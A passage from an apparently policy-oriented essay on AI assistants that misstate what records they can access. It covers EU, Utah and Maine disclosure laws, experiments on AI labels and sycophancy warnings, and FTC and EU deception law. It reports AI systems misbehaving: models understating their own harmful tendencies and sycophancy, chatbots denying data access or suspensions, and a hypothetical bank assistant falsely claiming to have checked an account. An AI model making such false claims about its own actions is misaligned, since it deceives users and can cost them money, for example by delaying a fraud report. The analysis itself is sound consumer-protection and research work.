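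Models made more favourable predictions when asked about "you" than about AI agents in general. For harmful behaviour, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they could see the exact questions. On a test of ability, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is more tentative than the rest. But they had predicted in advance that models would understate harmful behaviour, and the models did. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user who disagreed, whatever the subject.

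The larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage. Extra training on a model's own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

These findings are compatible with Lindsey's, because an injected concept is present in the network while the model is answering, whereas a tendency to give in to users exists only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the model contains a representation of that tendency. The model can still describe how AI assistants usually behave, because its training data includes a great deal about them. If a user asks an agent whether it would ever delete a database without permission, the answer "I would never do that" is mostly a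 statement about AI assistants in general, with a bias in the agent's favour. The agent's record would be better evidence of how it will behave.

Grok could not have learned why X had suspended it even through perfect introspection, because X made that decision outside the model. Grok would have needed a notice like the one Anthropic gave Claude.

### What Anthropic tells Claude about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its Claude apps. The Opus 5 prompt of 9 November 2026 begins with facts about the company's products "in case the person asks", including which version of Claude the user has selected and where else they can use it. It also lists settings that Claude can mention, such as web search, memory and searching past chats, and links to Anthropic's documentation on writing prompts. From this list alone, Claude can tell a user that a memory feature exists, but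 not whether that user has switched it on.

The notice about the June suspension comes with instructions for answering questions about it. In the version Willison quotes, Claude should confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and should not deny the suspension, as Grok denied its own. It should treat the export controls like any other current political topic and describe them fairly without giving personal opinions. Since things may have changed, Claude should search for newer information if it can and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website. The notice and instructions tell Claude where its information comes from and when to look elsewhere. Grok's contradictory answers suggest it lacked such guidance. These are Anthropic's instructions, and they don't show how often Claude follows them.

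Some of the prompt's information about the conversation is uncertain. According to one passage, the user may have selected another model, Claude Fable 5, and the system may have redirected their query. Claude can't tell from that passage alone whether this happened. If the user asks which model they originally chose, Claude would have to say it doesn't know, to be accurate, unless it has a record of the switch.

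The published text is also incomplete. When Willison asked Claude about a section on ending conversations that was missing from Anthropic's page, Claude replied that the section came from "a different layer" and that the core prompt is followed by further blocks for whichever features are on, such as memory and web search. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left out crucial portions. If these blocks were in its input, Claude was in a good position to describe them, just as Grok had been able to repeat the instruction about Musk and Trump. But users can't check Claude's description against the published prompt, because Anthropic hasn't published those blocks.

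## Whether disclosure corrects false beliefs about access

Assistants can misreport what they can see and do, so users need that information from the companies that offer the assistants. Companies already give several kinds of notice, any of which the shop with the refund assistant could put above its chat box.

| Notice | Example | False belief it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You are chatting with an AI" | A member of staff is answering me |
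| Error warning | "AI can make mistakes" | The answers are always right |
| Access | "This assistant can't see your orders" | It looked up my refund |
| Interests | "We have told this assistant to offer store credit first" | It is giving me neutral advice |

A customer could believe the other three notices and still think that the assistant had opened their order. The identity notice might even encourage this mistake if the customer assumes that a computer simply reads out the record. The customer could also take the error warning to mean that the assistant occasionally misreads the orders it opens. The access notice corrects the belief that the assistant opened the order, but it doesn't replace the error warning, because an assistant with access to orders can still make mistakes about them.

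Identity notices help with some false beliefs about credentials. A patient who thinks a nurse is typing will learn that the answers come from software, but may still think a nurse has checked them.

### The EU's rule on chatbots

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026), a later date of 2 December 2026 applies only to a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market in August.

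The Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A shop that commissioned its own chatbot could therefore be a provider even if OpenAI had trained the model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply with these obligations. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but put off formal adoption until the translations were ready, as its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains. It now describes them as adopted and offers the translations on its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November.

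The Commission considers it enough, in most cases, to give one prominent notice before the first interaction. It expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial, legal and health advice and complaints handling. A notice that appears only in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website uses AI. The Commission suggests putting a label at the top of an email from an AI agent. If these rules had applied in April 2025, Cursor's customers in the EU should have learned from such a label that Sam was a bot.

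The Commission wants these notices to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust", but the only fact it requires providers to convey in every case is that the other party is artificial. A shop's notice that read only "This assistant can't see your orders" would probably not meet this requirement, because customers wouldn't learn from it that they were dealing with AI. "You are chatting with an AI" would usually be enough, even if customers then assumed that the AI could see their orders.

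The guidelines go a little further for AI agents. An agent that books a hotel or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is an AI and who it is acting for. This is a limited disclosure of interests, since it helps the hotel judge whose side the agent is on. The agent should also identify itself again to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. The Commission doesn't ask for a list of the records the agent opened.

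The exception for obvious cases may cover many of the assistants with the most access. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, includes coding assistants and a company's internal assistants for HR, legal advice and IT support as examples of systems that generally need no notice, provided that the staff have suitable training. That makes sense for identity, because these users know they are talking to software. But they may not know what the software can access, as with the Australian research staff who knew that Copilot was software but were unsure what it could read.

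Article 50 leaves other EU and national transparency duties in place, so a company might still have to disclose access under a different law.

### Chatbot laws in Utah, Maine and California

Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), in effect since 7 May 2025, a company that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer asks, and often only then. The question must be a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is human or AI, so "Can you see my account?" would not count.

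The Utah Legislature (2025) requires professionals in regulated occupations to give prominent notice when their use of AI is high-risk, even if nobody asks. They must also follow all the usual rules of their occupation when they provide services through AI. A company can avoid enforcement action under these provisions if its AI makes a clear disclosure at the start of every interaction and throughout it. A bill version of this safe harbour listed three acceptable facts to disclose, all about the system's identity: that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant.

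According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the Utah law's duty to answer such questions used to cover dealings between businesses and with employees, but the 2025 amendment limited it to consumer transactions.

Utah prohibits companies from using a mental health chatbot to advertise a specific product during a conversation unless the chatbot clearly identifies the advertisement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). A user would then know that someone had an interest in the recommendation, but not whether the chatbot had seen any medical records.

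The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear and conspicuous notice that it isn't. This applies whether or not the consumer asks. A breach counts as an unfair trade practice. The law took effect on 24 September 2025, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*.

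Earlier, in 2018, California made it unlawful for a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021, *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*). This law, too, concerns a mistake about identity.

None of these provisions requires a company to disclose which records its chatbot can access. A bank could comply with the Maine law by labelling its chatbot "not a human" without telling customers whether the chatbot had read their statements.

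A law that requires disclosure when a customer asks works only if the software recognises the question. In January 2021 Gros and colleagues put 100 versions of "Are you a robot?" to several systems. Google Assistant confirmed that it was not human in 35 cases and Amazon's Alexa in 15, and most of Alexa's confirmations were unclear. These systems predate ChatGPT, so the figures are out of date. Questions about access are still harder to answer reliably, because "I am an AI" is true of every chatbot, while the right answer to "Can you see my account?" depends on the deployment and sometimes on whether the customer has logged in.

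### What identity labels and warnings change

Two large experiments in 2026 tested whether notices affect how people respond to a chatbot. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-5.6. They ran the experiment in the last week of July, just before Article 50 took effect, and used 60 issues on which chatbots had changed people's opinions in earlier research. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

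One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout the chat. The third group's card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to conceal its aim.

| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the policy on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
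| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw only this label correctly recalled it afterwards. After adjusting for the issue, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points and could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also barely affected how warm or manipulative people found the chatbot.

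The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one.

Participants hadn't known the chatbot's instructions, and reading them roughly halved its persuasive effect. People who had read them silently argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. However, the card showing the instructions revealed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An instruction to conceal something is an unusually good reason for suspicion. A notice that an assistant can't open customers' orders gives no comparable reason, and might have a much smaller effect.

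The other experiment tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, an older model, that was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no banner or one of three banners throughout the chat. The table gives each banner's effect relative to no banner as *d*, the difference in standard deviations.

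| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's moral qualities | Belief that they were in the right | Intention to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may validate users even when they are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

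The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, and made them less inclined to use it again. But none of the changes in the last two columns was statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that any banner made people less sure they were right or more willing to apologise.

The two sycophancy warnings may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not confirm. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a banner as ineffective only if they could exclude an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the warnings' confidence intervals extended to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20.

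Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether "may make mistakes" warnings are similarly limited. Some evidence suggests they are. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which beginner programmers assumed that a language model's code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs.

Neither experiment measured beliefs about access. Their topics were government policy and personal quarrels, which the chatbot could discuss at length without opening anyone's records. The results are still relevant to access notices. The persuasion experiment suggests that a notice is more likely to work if it gives people relevant information they lack. Many users lack this information about access. The sycophancy experiment suggests that people can lower their opinion of a chatbot without changing what they do with its advice.

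A direct test could show every participant the reply "Yes, we have approved your refund" and vary only the disclosure notice. Researchers would then ask participants whether they thought the assistant had opened the order, and record who checked the order page.

### Four premises behind access notices

The argument for access notices depends on users noticing the information, understanding it and applying it to the answer in front of them, and on the information remaining true as the product changes. If any of these conditions fails, the customer may go on believing that the assistant looked up the refund.

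A disclosure that nearly every customer notices can still fail for most of them, because some are lost at each later step. Suppose that 98% of customers notice the disclosure, roughly the share who recalled the label in the persuasion experiment, that 80% of those understand it, that 50% of those apply it, and that it is accurate for 95% of those who apply it. The last three figures are invented. The disclosure would then work for 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.95 of customers, or about 37%. Making it bigger so that everybody noticed it would raise this only to 38%. If instead 75% of those who understood it applied it, the figure would rise to 56%.

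Paid participants probably read a card more carefully than a customer in a hurry for a refund. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing notices that appear everywhere, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their own notice might lose its effect with repetition. A company could respond by telling customers that the assistant can't open orders only when it matters, such as when a customer types "Has my refund been approved?", and leaving the notice out when a customer asks about delivery charges.

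Software would have to recognise such questions, which seems feasible. In 2021, Gros and colleagues trained a classifier to separate questions asking whether the system is a robot from similar-looking remarks, and it was 89.5% accurate on phrases from people who had not contributed to its training data. Questions about records take more varied forms, but language models have improved a lot since then. Cases are harder when the customer reveals no assumption about access, as in "My refund is late".

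Customers could understand a phrase like "connected to our systems" in many different ways. A notice also has to correct expectations that users already have. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study in which people commonly expected the replies of an assistant with tools to come from looking things up rather than from training data.

Wording that names a record and an action can help, as in "This assistant can't see your orders", because people can understand it without knowing how a model works. The results of GOV.UK Chat's introductory messages suggest that most people can take in plain notices. Positive statements are harder to word, since a customer who reads "This assistant can see your orders" might conclude that it can also approve refunds.

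The sycophancy experiment gives the most reason to doubt that people apply a disclosure to the answer they are reading, because their opinions of the chatbot changed but their decisions hardly did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, since people often accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

An access notice can avoid some of this by referring to a particular reply: "This answer comes from our general refund rules. The assistant has not opened your order." The customer only has to open the order page, without resisting flattery or admitting to a bias. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had no record that would settle who was right in a quarrel. This difference is a reason to expect access notices to do better, but nobody has shown that they do.

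A general notice that the assistant can see orders may also make customers more confident in an answer that the model generated without checking their order. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a false sense of understanding a system made people rely on it more.

A notice about what an assistant can access can become false when the product changes. OpenAI's Python tool for GPT-4 was optional at first and later became a default feature, so a help page written in the first few months would soon have been wrong. Access can also differ between two customers on the same day if only one has logged in.

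A company could generate the notice automatically from the deployment's current settings, so that the notice would change as soon as the order database was disconnected. But the settings don't show whether the connection works. If a privacy filter blanked out the refund status, as in some of the failures that Sethi and colleagues tested, the notice would still list access that the assistant no longer had.

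A company's disclosure may also be false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make this point about disclosures of purpose and argue that they should be binding and open to audit. Access is probably easier to audit than purpose. An inspector could create a test order, ask the assistant about its refund status, change the status from "approved" to "refused" and ask again. If the answer never changed with the record over repeated trials, the claim of access would be false in practice, even if the settings showed that the assistant had access.

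### Specification sheets and marks for missing features

O'Brien and colleagues propose a standard "specs sheet" on the interface, or a set of icons for common features such as web search and running code. The sheet would describe the deployment rather than the model, which its maker describes in a model card. For the version of the refund assistant that reads only the shop's help pages, a sheet might look like this.

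| Can this assistant... | Answer |
|---|---|
| read our public help pages? | Yes |
| see your orders or refunds? | No |
| approve a refund? | No |
| pass a message to our staff? | No |
| remember this chat next time? | No |

An ordinary product page would list only the first row. O'Brien and colleagues argue that marking the absence of features people commonly assume may be more important, since users tend to overestimate automated assistants. For example, an assistant could show a crossed-out order icon beside the text box, where a customer would see it without opening the sheet. But icons can be ambiguous. A crossed-out globe might mean that the assistant can't search the web or that it can't tell where the user is.

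No disclosure sheet can list everything an assistant lacks, so a company has to choose what to include. Its own chat logs would be a good guide. In WildChat, four kinds of request made up nearly all the mistaken requests that O'Brien and colleagues found, which suggests that a short list could cover most of them. A shop would need a different list, and would have to update it as users' expectations change.

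Indicators of the features an assistant has are also useful when users underestimate its access. A location icon in Snapchat's My AI could have shown users that the chatbot received their city, even while it denied this in the chat. For that to work, the icon would have to depend on the data actually sent to the model.

Research on labels for AI models gives some guidance on designing disclosures. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about AI model labels that resemble the EU's energy labels for appliances. The labels covered properties such as energy use and prediction quality. Interviewees generally found them easier to understand than research papers, model cards and other technical reports, though some misread parts of them. They disagreed about whether companies should certify their own products or use an outside body,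 and their trust depended partly on the issuer's credibility. One compared the label to those on washing machines and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

Most of these people worked with AI, and only one rated their AI skills as beginner level, so ordinary customers might struggle more. The labels also described models, so they couldn't show whether a particular shop had connected its assistant to its orders.

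### A record of what the assistant opened

A specification sheet describes what an assistant can open in general. To find out what it opened for a particular answer, a customer would need a record of the tool calls and the documents that reached the model. For a refund question, it could be as short as this:

- Opened: help page on refunds, 10:42
- Tried to open: your latest order, 10:42, no usable status returned
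- Changed: nothing

The software that carries out the tool calls would have to write this record, because a record written by the model could be as false as the promises ChatGPT made to Allan Brooks. A customer could then see that the assistant had access to orders but had retrieved no information about their own order. Neither an identity label nor a specification sheet can show this.

The record would be more informative than most citations because it would include only pages that reached the model before it answered. It would also include failed searches, which citations normally leave out. It would not show whether the model had used the material properly. For example, the database might return "refused" and the model might still answer "approved", so the record should include the returned value whenever the customer has a right to see it.

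Some details would need protection. An office assistant that listed every file it had searched could reveal the title of a confidential document, and a bank might not want to describe its fraud checks. On long tasks, an agent may open hundreds of pages, and few people would read the full list. Even with short lists of citations, participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment seldom checked the links. The reply could link to the full record and include one line on the point the customer is most likely to get wrong, such as "Your order: not opened."

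## When a false impression of access is unlawful deception

The chatbot laws in the EU, Utah and Maine are mainly about telling customers that they are talking to a machine. A company can obey them and still leave customers believing that the machine has read their records. Whether that is lawful depends on the general rules against misleading consumers, which predate ChatGPT and cover almost anything a business does to sell or support its products.

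### The American test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which enforces the Act, issued a policy statement in 1983 on how it decides what is deceptive, and it still uses the same test. *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a legal handbook, quotes its three elements, which amount to this:

- A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead the consumer.
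- The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice must be material.

A claim is material if it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product, as the FTC (2016) explained in a later statement on advertisements that look like news articles or other content.

The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was misled, because a claim need only be likely to mislead, as the media policy group Free Press (2026) points out. The agency also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, which matters here because usually nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words.

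Under the 1983 statement, the FTC considers the overall impression created by the whole advertisement, transaction or course of dealing, so a page of true sentences can be deceptive if reasonable people come away believing something false. For example, an advertisement laid out as a news article can mislead readers about who wrote it even if every sentence is true. A practice can be deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable people, even if most consumers would interpret it differently.

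### The European and British tests

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005. The UK's version is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose viewpoint counts | A consumer acting reasonably | The average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect | The same |
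| What can mislead | A representation, omission or practice | False information, a deceptive overall presentation or the omission of material information | Much the same |
| What it must be likely to affect | Conduct or decisions about a product | A "transactional decision", such as whether to buy, pay, keep a product or use a contractual right | Much the same |

Under the EU directive, a presentation can be misleading even if every fact in it is correct. The directive's ban on false statements applies only to listed subjects, including the product's main characteristics, the trader's qualifications and the customer's rights. The UK Act also covers any other matter relevant to a transactional decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the UK rules, without going to court first.

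In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's one-off mistake could be a misleading practice. The Hungarian cable company UPC had given a departing customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period. The court reached this conclusion even though only one customer was involved, the mistake was honest and the customer could have found the right date elsewhere.

The European Commission wants to update consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. Its concerns include addictive design, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and "dark patterns" (designs that push people into choices they didn't intend). The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal would still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so the 2005 directive remains the test for now.

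### A bank that hasn't checked

Suppose a customer notices a $240 debit card payment they don't recognise. They log in to their bank's app and ask its assistant, which carries the bank's name and logo, whether anything is wrong. A "Searching" message appears for two seconds, then the assistant replies, "I have checked your account and everything looks normal." Small grey print under the text box warns that AI can make mistakes. The assistant has no access to customer accounts, and the "Searching" message runs on a timer. The customer decides they must have forgotten the purchase and doesn't call the fraud team.

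The FTC couldn't actually bring this case, because Congress put banks outside its authority. Federal banking regulators enforce Section 5 against banks instead, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforces a separate ban on deceptive practices using essentially the same three elements, so the legal analysis would be similar.

### Whose claim is it?

Under the FTC's policy on food advertising, the first step is to identify the representations a company has made. "I have checked your account" is an express claim about something the bank's service has done. The statement appeared in the bank's app in reply to a question the bank had invited. If an employee had typed it, few people would doubt that the bank had made the claim.

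The bank could reply that the sentence was a malfunction, like a misprinted receipt, because no employee typed it. A model generated it for one customer, and its reply to the next might have been that it couldn't see accounts. The FTC's latest draft policy on AI gives this argument some support. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* (2026), wrong answers that result from real technical limits do not violate Section 5 on their own under the draft.

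This defence would be reasonable for an assistant that can look up accounts but once failed to make the tool call. It is much weaker for an assistant with no connection to accounts, because the bank knew before launch that any claim to have looked at one would be false. The bank only had to find out whether the model ever made that claim, not predict how accurately it would describe an account, and ordinary testing could well have revealed the problem. After a few complaints or a look through the chat logs, the bank would find it harder still to call the claim an accident.

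Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticised human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to avoid liability by blaming the software. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" His remarks were not a ruling and concerned agents that take actions, but the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that a bank had told to answer customers' questions. In the EU, the UPC case would make it difficult for the bank to argue that one wrong reply to one customer doesn't count.

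The digital rights group EFF (2026) raises a different objection, that the First Amendment prevents the FTC from deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. This objection is serious when the output concerns history or politics. It is much weaker when a bank tells a customer something false about its own service, because that is clearly commercial speech, and the First Amendment doesn't protect commercial speech that is false.

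### Can a logo or a "Searching" message be a claim?

The "Searching" message is easier to attribute to the bank than the model's reply is, because a person at the bank or a supplier wrote the word and set the timer. A customer who has just asked about their account will probably take "Searching" to mean a search of the account, particularly when the next thing on the screen is "I have checked". That weakens any argument by the bank that the word is vague and that the software was at least searching for an answer.

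In 2019 the FTC brought a case about a similar display. It alleged that Office Depot, an American shop chain, had used a program that appeared to scan customers' computers for malware. According to the complaint, the result depended entirely on whether the customer had answered "yes" to any of four questions beforehand. Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, paid a total of $35 million to settle. The case was stronger than the bank example because customers had paid for repairs they may not have needed, and the FTC also alleged that the companies knew about the problem. But both involve the same false impression, created by showing people a check that had no effect on the answer.

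A logo is a weaker basis for a claim, because it truthfully identifies who runs the service. It would be odd to treat every company's logo as a promise that its chatbot can open customer records. But a logo can still contribute to the overall impression. A bank's name makes "I have checked your account" plausible, while the same statement would be hard to believe from a chatbot on a stranger's website. If the assistant gave only general information about fraud, the bank's name alone probably wouldn't be deceptive, even though some customers might assume that the assistant could see their accounts.

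The bank could also mislead by omission. Under both the American and the European test, a company can be at fault for leaving out a fact that customers need to avoid being misled. If the assistant had replied only "Everything looks normal", the bank would not have expressly claimed to have checked, but the answer would still have implied that somebody or something had.

### What does a reasonable customer expect?

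Most people have now heard that chatbots make things up, so the bank could argue that in late 2026 no reasonable customer takes such a sentence at face value. This argument will probably get stronger as people become more familiar with AI, at least for general questions.

But the customer could know that chatbots make mistakes without knowing that this one couldn't see their account. They had logged in, and the rest of the app could show their balance and payments. Some banks do connect their assistants to accounts. As more do so, it becomes more reasonable to believe an assistant that says it has checked an account, so the false statement could become more misleading.

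Existing experiments don't measure this belief directly. The closest is the survey in which most people mistook Alexa's fake Wi-Fi message for a real one, but its results can't be applied to a banking app.

A regulator could commission a survey that shows one group the bank's actual reply and another group the same screen with "I can't see your account, but here is how to report a payment". Suppose, to use invented figures, that 62% of the first group and 12% of the second thought the assistant had opened the account. After subtracting the 12% who would have believed this anyway, the regulator could estimate that the reply misled about 50% of people. The FTC wouldn't normally need a survey for an express claim like "I have checked", because the meaning is plain from the words. A survey would be more useful for testing what people infer from the logo or the "Searching" message.

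The FTC's draft policy would also help the customer. According to *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, from the law firm Reed Smith, the draft asserts that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Accuracy can be hard to define for a summary of a disputed subject, but here it depends only on whether the assistant opened the account.

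### Does the falsehood matter to a decision?

The customer asked because they were deciding whether to call the fraud team, and the reply persuaded them not to. Delay can increase their liability. Under US federal rules, someone who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised payments. After that, the limit is usually $500, and can rise further if they don't report the payments within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows them.

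The FTC presumes that express claims are material. Under European law, the relevant decision could be whether to use a contractual right, such as the right to dispute a payment, so the customer doesn't have to be buying anything.

The bank has a better argument if the payment turns out to be genuine, because a proper check would have produced the same answer and the customer lost nothing. That would make it difficult to get compensation. But the FTC's test concerns whether a claim is likely to affect decisions, and customers have to decide before they know whether the answer is right. They stop checking because they think the payment has already been checked.

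Some false claims of access would not satisfy this element. Suppose a customer asked when the local branch opened and the assistant replied, "I have checked your account, and your branch opens at nine". The claim to have checked the account would be false, but it probably would not change what anyone did.

### Does small print cure it?

"AI can make mistakes" doesn't contradict "I have checked your account", because an error warning doesn't tell customers what the assistant can access.

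The FTC warned in its 1983 statement that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, because people may read only the headline. In its guidance on online advertising, it adds that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't cure a false one. For example, a shop that advertises "free delivery" can add "on orders over $30" nearby, but it can't add that delivery costs $5.

A more specific notice would give the bank a better defence. If "This assistant can't see your account" appeared in large type directly above the reply, the overall impression might be accurate, and a customer who ignored the notice might not be acting reasonably. But the notice would contradict the reply, and the customer might well believe the reply, which is more recent and more personal. Users of Snapchat's My AI similarly had to choose which of two conflicting statements to believe about its access to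 their location.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says a company may be able to avoid deception by making truthful statements about what its model aims to do. EFF objects that these disclaimers would make the free speech problem worse, since the government would in effect be telling developers how to describe their systems. This objection applies much less to a notice about access to accounts, because such a notice concerns a simple fact about the product.

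The bank could avoid the problem more easily by filtering the assistant's replies than by rewording its notice. Its software can record whether the assistant has made a tool call, so it could block any reply that claims the assistant checked something when it had not. The option of filtering replies also makes it harder to argue that the false claim was technically unavoidable.

On these facts, the customer has the better case at every step, and the timed "Searching" message probably makes it stronger than it would be with the generated sentence alone. The case would be much closer if the assistant had been connected and had only once failed to make the tool call.

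### Enforcement against claims about AI

Regulators have mostly pursued companies for what they wrote about their AI products. The best-known American case is the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which advertised its subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The complaint also covered a feature that was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which comes close to a false claim of having looked something up.

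The FTC's order, finalised in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibits the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Later in 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53% on general text. The company also said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the model had been trained or fine-tuned to work only on academic writing. The company's marketing, not the AI system itself, made this false claim about what the system had learned.

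State authorities can bring similar cases. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, a figure the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing.

None of these cases depended on a chatbot's statement about its own access. Companies' marketing is easier to challenge because it is the same for every customer, somebody approved it, and a regulator can save a copy. A statement generated by a chatbot may exist only in one customer's chat history and the company's logs. Utah's lawsuit against Snap is about an assistant's access to data, but the state's argument about Ghost Mode also relies on text that Snap wrote.

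### Italy's cases on warnings about false output

The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek over its failure to warn users properly about hallucinations. Before the case, the only disclaimer in the chat window was a generic phrase that began "AI-generated, for reference", according to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations*. The law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* adds that the authority criticised the warning for being only in English.

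The Italian Competition Authority closed the DeepSeek case in December 2025 by accepting the company's commitments, as GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports. In April 2026 the authority announced the result together with those of two similar cases, against the French company Mistral and the Turkish company behind the app NOVA AI (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). All three companies agreed to put permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window, and to warn people to verify the output before they buy or register. DeepSeek also agreed to invest in reducing hallucinations, while recognising that current technology can't prevent them entirely.

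The authority did not find that any of the companies had broken the law, and PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that it imposed no fines. The cases are therefore weak precedents, because they show what one regulator was willing to accept and no court had to decide whether the old warnings were unlawful.

The NOVA AI case comes closest of these to a dispute about what an assistant can draw on. NOVA AI gives users a single app for several companies' chatbots. Its maker agreed to make clear that the app only passes on their answers, without combining or processing them. A customer might otherwise have paid for it believing that it compared several models' answers and produced a better one. A warning about hallucinations would not correct that mistake, because the mistake is about the deployment.

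### The FTC's present policy

The FTC's attitude to AI has shifted under Ferguson. In 2024 the agency obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC shouldn't punish a developer because others could misuse a general-purpose tool. By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman and the FTC had cancelled the order. The agency continued to pursue false marketing cases, and its order against DoNotPay became final in the same period.

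On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, a company that steers its system's outputs towards ideological goals without telling users could be acting deceptively. The proposal followed an executive order by President Trump and is largely about state laws, especially Colorado's AI Act, which the FTC says could push companies into altering accurate results. Comments closed on 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August.

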